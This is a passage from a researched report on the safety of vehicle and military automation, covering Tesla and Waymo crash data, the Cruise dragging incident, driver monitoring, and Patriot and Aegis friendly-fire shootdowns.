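Most US investigations of partial automation have concerned Tesla, which sells Autopilot and a more advanced system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD can follow a route, make turns and change lanes, including on city streets, but despite its name it is partial automation.

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot, Collision Repair Mag reported, citing the Guardian. The agency concluded that Tesla's way of keeping drivers engaged "was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". In December 2023 Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot and changed their software remotely.

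In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating FSD in about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or turning into oncoming lanes, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a Tesla had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. The reports show a defect worth investigating, but not whether FSD runs red lights more often than human drivers do.

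Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla filed 2,439 reports up to December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, while no other car maker filed more than 99. This does not mean that Teslas are many times more dangerous, because Tesla learns of most crashes automatically through its cars' data connections. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The NTSB concluded that crashes with partial automation are probably underreported.

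The reports also don't include how many miles people drive with these systems on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report that mileage, but NHTSA has not done so. Tesla publishes its own comparison, but Senator Markey's office has questioned its basis.

Tesla withholds much of its crash reports, including the crash description and software version, as confidential business information. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matched the remaining details, such as the city, month and time, with local news. By October 2026, Electrek's reporters had linked nine fatal crashes to reports in which driver assistance was on, although the original news coverage had not mentioned it. In one of these crashes, a Tesla killed a motorcyclist in Ohio, and news reports had not identified the car as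 a Tesla. Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further cases that November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Electrek is highly critical of Tesla, but its matches rest on Tesla's own filings. The matches show that police and news accounts can leave out the involvement of automation, but not that automation caused the deaths. In two of the nine cases, in Florida and Arizona, another vehicle ran into a Tesla that had stopped in a motorway lane with driver assistance on. The system may have stopped the car for no reason or because the driver had become unresponsive. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* points out that the public reports also do not show whether the cars were using Autopilot or FSD.

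A 2026 crash near Houston shows how hard it can be to tell whether the driver or the car was in control. A Tesla Model 3 drove into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. NHTSA began an investigation. Electrek reports that Tesla said the driver had overridden the system. If he had, a report that driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the crash could be accurate and still mislead readers about who was controlling the car.

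Electrek objects that the public gets crash details only when they favour Tesla. If full details become public only for crashes in which the system was not at fault, the system will look safer than it is. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

### Monitoring the driver

Regulators and manufacturers have mostly responded to inattentive drivers by adding a second automatic system to monitor them. Early versions measured force on the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, because even a driver with both hands on the wheel may be looking elsewhere.

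Cameras that track the eyes and head are better, but they measure where a driver is looking, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The cameras in these cars were also not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. The two BlueCruise crashes exposed simpler faults that designers could correct: a timer that was too easy to reset and a camera that could not distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it.

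Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, already has stricter standards. To earn a top rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. The car must also detect phones held near the top of the steering wheel. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver's glances would have counted as distraction.

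An additional warning might not have saved the other driver. The Ford did sound an alert eight seconds before the crash, when the Honda was already in view, but its driver went back to his screen. A monitoring system helps only if drivers respond by looking at the road long enough to understand what is happening. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took about 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took about 1.5 seconds and did not crash. Limiting long glances away from the road should therefore help, but the evidence is indirect.

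The NTSB's evidence for making effective monitoring compulsory was also indirect. It cited NHTSA's continuing research, the stricter tests by Euro NCAP and IIHS, and the faults it had found when investigating crashes. This evidence gives good reason to think that monitoring can detect more inattention, but it does not measure how many crashes monitoring prevents. Mueller reports that some methods of regaining drivers' attention work better than others.

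Designers can also give drivers more to do. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching off the automation. According to research cited by the NTSB, sharing the steering keeps drivers more engaged, although the car stays less precisely in the centre of its lane. Similarly, people in the complacency experiments caught more failures after a spell of manual control. A smoother system can make drivers less engaged. Drivers of a later version of one manufacturer's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, spent considerably more time on other activities than drivers of the earlier version.

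Drivers' beliefs about a system also matter. In an IIHS survey of owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers, between 12 and 52 percent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. These owners also reported doing more things other than driving while at the wheel. The San Antonio driver knew how BlueCruise worked, but knowing a system's limits is not enough, because each uneventful journey gives a driver another reason to trust the system.

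The European Union has required new models since 2024, and all new cars since July 2026, to have systems that warn distracted drivers, whether or not the car has partial automation. It also requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. Dutch regulators approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 under a United Nations regulation, after 18 months of assessment.

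The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring and does not require cars to record whether partial automation was on. In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA adopt both requirements. The NTSB also repeated its call for systems that detect drunk drivers and stop or limit the car. Congress had ordered NHTSA's parent department to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline and has not set a date for the final rule.

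## Taxis without drivers

A driverless vehicle drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, with nobody at the wheel to take over. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It opened its taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs in more than ten cities.

Removing the driver ends the problem of drivers supervising a car badly. Nobody has to watch the road for hours or take over within two seconds, and the software is never drunk or sleepy. But drivers also do things that designers find hard to list in advance, such as obeying a police officer's hand signals or getting out to check when something thumps under the car. Without a driver, the software has to handle these tasks or get help from a person.

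When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at its camera images and answers or suggests a route. The software still does the driving. Like Bainbridge's operator answering an alarm, the agent has not watched the scene develop, though the car can usually wait for the reply. Waymo told Senator Markey in early 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

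All the cars also run much the same software, so they are open to correlated failure, where one fault affects many cars at once. If Waymo's software misreads a new road layout, the mistake can recur wherever its cars encounter that layout, whereas a human driver who misreads it endangers only one car. However, one good correction can also fix the whole fleet.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and injuries to people outside the Waymo vehicle.

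*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96 percent less frequent than for human drivers (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). For junction crashes in which an airbag inflated, the reduction was 91 percent (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo. Waymo paid for the analysis and its own staff did it, but the crashes come from reports that the company must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An earlier version of the analysis passed peer review.

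The result depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis run. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways, because the comparison covers ordinary streets. They weight the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If its cars did half their driving downtown, where people had six crashes per million miles, and half in a suburb where people had two, the baseline would be four crashes per million miles.

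This weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing San Francisco's driverless cars with a national average would have made them look worse than they are.

The researchers also adjust the human injury rate upward to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. This correction favours Waymo, and nobody knows whether the national estimate holds in these cities. Without the correction, the 82 percent reduction would shrink to about 74 percent. Crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82 percent, with no such correction, so underreporting cannot explain most of the reduction.

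| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
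| All types, including others | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

Based on about 183 injury crashes with Waymo, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total reduction is roughly 79 to 85 percent. Crashes with serious injury or death are much rarer, so the interval for their reduction is wider, at roughly 85 to 99 percent. The published percentages imply three such crashes with Waymo against 58 expected. Both intervals account only for chance, and errors in the human baseline would widen them.

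Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, the type in which it improves least on human drivers. A cautious car may stop when the driver behind doesn't expect it, as cars with anti-lock brakes may have done. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on an IIHS study in which driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40 percent less often. Any collisions caused by unexpected stops did not push the total above the human rate.

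The baseline includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or in old cars. That makes it the right comparison for measuring Waymo's effect on today's roads, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its cars do an unusually large share of their driving then. The record also provides little evidence about other kinds of places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and none of the five cities has much snow.

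### What the insurers found

Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, led two studies of insurance claims with Waymo. Insurers have a financial interest in measuring claim rates accurately, but the studies are not independent, because Waymo staff co-wrote them. The studies counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a car's insurer for damage or injury. These claims reflect the harm a driver is responsible for more closely than a count of all crashes does.

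The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property claims and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the second, which covered 25.3 million miles in four cities and found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving recent models, which have more crash-avoidance features, so newer cars alone do not account for Waymo's advantage. The injury result rests on only two claims, when about 26 would have been expected.

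The most useful outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, which insurers fund. It used crash reports from all driverless operators between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers often don't report much worse ones. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, then kept the 22 percent of the remaining 736 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

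Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars driving themselves, over about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. Given random variation in a count of 64, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

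Results varied widely by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, which may explain part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures, and the choice of streets for the human baseline could explain more. There is good evidence for an overall reduction, but not for a precise figure in any one city.

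IIHS relied on mileage figures reported by Waymo, and it could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. Its results are consistent with the fall in junction and single-vehicle crashes that Waymo found, but this method cannot measure how often a company's cars crash.

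We can't judge one driverless taxi operator's safety by another's record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares early driverless taxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate over about a million miles, while Cruise's was well above it over about three-quarters of a million.

Cheap taxis could also increase exposure to crashes by adding miles of driving. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before crashes increased, but the threshold depends on how much human driving its taxis replace. If its injury crash rate is 82 percent lower than that of human drivers, a Waymo can drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes increase. Empty trips between passengers are unlikely to add that many miles. But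 if a passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the taxi trip replaces no human driving, because the bus runs anyway, and every mile adds some risk.

### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco junction against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The Bolt braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Then it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

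Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. The car's software detected a collision but got the woman's position wrong and classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact so that the car would not block traffic. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. The car stopped for good only when the software detected that a wheel was not turning as it should and classified this as a mechanical fault.

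Pulling over after a minor knock is sensible, and Cruise had added the manoeuvre for safety. As with MCAS, a protective function acted on incorrect information. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Some human drivers do flee with a victim under the car, but a careful driver who had just stopped for a person in the road would remember that she was there.

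The next morning Cruise met officials from NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the city. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. The company was intent on correcting news reports that blamed its car for the first collision. In the meetings, Cruise's representatives played a video but did not say anything about the dragging, expecting the video to show it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

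The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond after a collision. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel found poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no plan to deceive them. Even if that is right, leaving out the car's second movement could have hidden a fault that every Cruise car shared. Investigators can question the driver after an ordinary crash, but here the company held nearly all the evidence, and a regulator who did not know about the second movement had no reason to ask for a correction.

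### One fault, thousands of cars

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. The company recalled its fleet in December 2025. It said its software fix had reached every car by 17 November.

The correction does not seem to have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known incidents came after the software update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a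 recall query* notes that Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing.

Remote assistance can fail here too. The NTSB found that in one Austin case in January 2026, a Waymo asked a remote agent whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year by the estimate of state school-transport officials. Nobody has published how often Waymos and human drivers do this per bus they encounter, so we can't tell from the 25 violations whether Waymo is worse. The violations do show that a company can believe it has fixed a whole fleet when it hasn't. None of them appears in the crash statistics, because no child was hurt.

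In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven into motorway sections closed for roadworks in Phoenix and San Francisco. NHTSA said that all the recalled cars had the software fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's motorways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV cited three cars that had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and a fourth that had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls days later, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned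 closed motorway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane fault, for which it was still working on a remedy.

These events do not contradict the 82 percent reduction, which covers only ordinary streets. But a good record there is weak evidence of safety on motorways, where the cars have driven less and mistakes happen at higher speed.

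The fleet can also stop all at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a junction with dead lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of these that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm what they had detected. The remote team was large enough to handle scattered problems, but not so many requests at once. Cars waiting in the road for answers blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

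Designers make driverless cars stop by default when they cannot interpret a situation, because stopping is usually less dangerous than continuing to move. But a stopped car can still do harm by delaying other people. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine or driving into an emergency scene. If a patient dies because an ambulance arrives late, the death will not count as a crash. Stopping by default shifts risk from passengers to people who may never have used the service, and nobody has measured how much.

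### Why deaths take so long to compare

Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury. It makes no such claim about deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles to compare them. Fatal crashes are rare per mile even with human drivers, so a fleet can drive for years before its number of fatal crashes is statistically meaningful.

Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5 percent when rN is about 3. After N miles without a death, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that the fleet's true rate is below about 3/N. If human drivers cause h deaths per mile, a fleet has to drive about 3/h miles without a death to show in this way that it is no deadlier than they are.

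Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this point about driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). With the death rate of the time, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would take 100 test cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night. The current US rate, by NHTSA's estimate for 2025, is about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so the answer has hardly changed:

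3 ÷ 0.000000011 ≈ 273 million miles

Every death raises the requirement, whether or not the driverless car was at fault.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/N | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8/N | 705 million |

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance needed to show a death rate below the national rate if no one had died. But in January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With even one death, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police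 quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The mileage figures run only to June, so they don't cover that crash.

Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. Leaving out such cases would mean also leaving out deaths in the human baseline where a driver was merely present, which is often not possible from police records. The national rate is also a rough baseline, because it includes motorways and country roads and counts people killed, while Waymo's other comparisons count vehicles involved in crashes.

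Average human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so one or two deaths in a fleet over that distance would be weak evidence that it is safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a system with a 20 percent lower death rate would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of showing that it is safer. At Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, roughly 200 million miles a year, driving that far would take more than fifty years.

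A large improvement would take much less time to prove. If Waymo's true death rate is 80 percent below the human rate, in line with its injury record, the same method would have a better than four in five chance of proving some improvement by about 570 million miles. At the 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that mileage around the end of 2027, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

Until then the best evidence about deaths is indirect. Speeding, drink and distraction cause many fatal crashes, and Waymo's software eliminates all three. The large fall in serious injuries also makes a rise in deaths unlikely, if both have the same causes. But a new failure mode could increase deaths even as serious injuries fall, for instance a fault that rarely matters on city streets but sends cars into closed motorway lanes at speed.

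The arithmetic treats each mile as a separate trial of the same driver, an assumption that correlated failure also undermines. Waymo repeatedly changes its software, and its total combines the miles driven by every version. A new version keeps much of what made the old ones safe, but 271 million miles driven by earlier versions cannot rule out a fault introduced by the latest update.

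## Patriot missile batteries: air defence that shot down friendly aircraft

A driverless taxi that cannot interpret a scene can usually stop and wait for help, but an air-defence battery has no such safe default, because a missile its crew leaves alone may kill the people they protect. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the failure to a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to go so long without a restart.

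A ballistic missile can leave a crew only seconds to decide, and several may arrive at once. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains that people cannot carry out every step of an interception by hand in that time. He worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and became one of the sharpest critics of how the Army used it, but he still thinks a mass missile attack requires a high degree of automation, since operators who insisted on checking every target would let some through.

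### How Patriot chose its targets

Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by speed, location, flight path and radio emissions. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken.

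In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, and an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator works from the computer's classification in both modes, so a friendly aircraft is in danger whenever the computer misclassifies it as a threat.

Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Scud missiles were too fast to engage any other way, and the Army came to believe that the automatic mode worked. (*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999)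 reviewed the long public dispute over how many Scuds Patriot really stopped.) By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a board of inquiry's findings. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew of a Patriot battery, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to do so in self-defence. They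 fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew had no reason to use the procedure for returning with broken IFF. The battery could send encrypted signals, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left that mode working.

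The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with that picture.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Such training makes automation bias likely. Requiring a person's approval adds protection only if the person has information the computer lacks, or enough time and skill to question its classification. This crew had little such information, time or skill.

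### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each shot.

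About a week after the F-16 incident, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks", Ding writes. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

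The standby rule was supposed to put a human decision back into the process. It did, but the decision depended on a switch, and the person giving the order misunderstood what it did. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, a criticism that Hawley thought relied on hindsight.

### Crew training and system design

Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. But after the Gulf War, the Army staffed Patriot batteries with less experienced crews and trained them less. The remaining training was largely rote drills, which prepared crews to follow procedures but not to doubt a classification. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to believe that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice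 fully automated, whatever its official mode.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have made much difference, given how little time and information the crews had. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected this nor covered it in training. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also performed poorly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

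Better training could well have prevented the F/A-18 pilot's death, because a director who understood the automatic mode would not have given the order that destroyed the aircraft. The Tornado shootdown is a stronger argument for better design, because narrower criteria and working IFF would have protected the aircraft more reliably than asking a crew under apparent attack to hold its fire. Hawley himself blames design as well as training, since the Army put off most testing with operators until it was too late to change much.

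By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications. But training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose a hypothetical computer recognises every hostile missile but also classifies 1 percent of friendly tracks as hostile. If there is one hostile missile among 1,000 friendly tracks, the computer will report eleven targets. A crew that fires at all of them will fire at ten friendly tracks, even though the computer classified 99 percent of the tracks correctly.

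| Invented 1% error rate applied to | Hostile missiles | Friendly tracks | False targets | Share of targets that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet day | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| A mass attack | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| The numbers from Iraq in 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 410 | 2% |

Patriot's procedures suited a mass attack, in which trusting the computer makes sense. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriot had nine ballistic missile engagements, which is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in the field, the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

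Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, a rate far below 1 percent. Flights are only a rough measure of exposure, since the F/A-18 shootdown began with a ghost track. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, real or supposed, so these two mistakes made up 18 percent of its engagements.

A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it fails independently of the first. If 99 percent of the wrongly classified aircraft in the quiet-day example gave a correct IFF reply, the ten false targets would fall to an average of 0.1. The Tornado's crew did not know that their aircraft had lost this protection.

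### Missiles stopped and aircrew killed

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. No ballistic missile killed any coalition troops, but Patriot killed three friendly aircrew.

Nobody knows how many people the nine missiles would have killed. The total would have had to be more than three to outweigh the three deaths Patriot caused. Many missiles land harmlessly, but a single one killed 28 people at Dhahran, so Patriot probably saved more coalition lives than it took. It also shifted risk from troops on the ground to the aircrew flying above them.

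Victoria Samson, an analyst quoted in *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), pointed out that the Iraqi missiles that Patriot intercepted were slower and easier to hit than Scuds. She also pointed out that Patriot could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board replied that the Iraqi missiles were still fairly demanding targets because of their short range and the large areas Patriot had to cover.

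A favourable total does not mean that the friendly deaths were necessary for the interceptions. The battery fired in self-defence at the Tornado, which had been misidentified as an anti-radiation missile, and none of the nine missiles was of that type. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado without letting any ballistic missiles through.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The rule made aircrew safer but left ground troops less protected from the ballistic missiles Patriot was there to stop, because these often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission. Hawley writes that it was luck that no more missiles came.

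### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them automatically while a person supervises. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. The Army preferred automatic operation and taught its crews to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and warned them that IFF might malfunction.

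The Navy's approach should make it harder for a false classification to lead directly to a shot, but it also gives people more chances to misread correct data. In July 1988, during a fight with Iranian boats, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacking fighter might, although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing.

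Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly, which is true of its measurements but less so of its design. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle. An engineer on the project had argued in the 1970s for adding this information. Ding also describes evidence that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

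The comparison shows that doctrine can change which mistakes are likely, but it cannot show which service's approach was safer, because neither system has a published rate of wrongful shots per aircraft tracked and the circumstances differed greatly. Some of the evidence for the Navy's sceptical attitude comes from a 1991 training manual, three years after the Vincennes disaster. Even that manual told crews to assume an aircraft was hostile if time was short and the aircraft did not give the correct IFF reply, which is close to what the Patriot crew did.

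### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the accident avoidable and blamed it on rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication. The finding about equipment does not establish that automation caused the shootdown.

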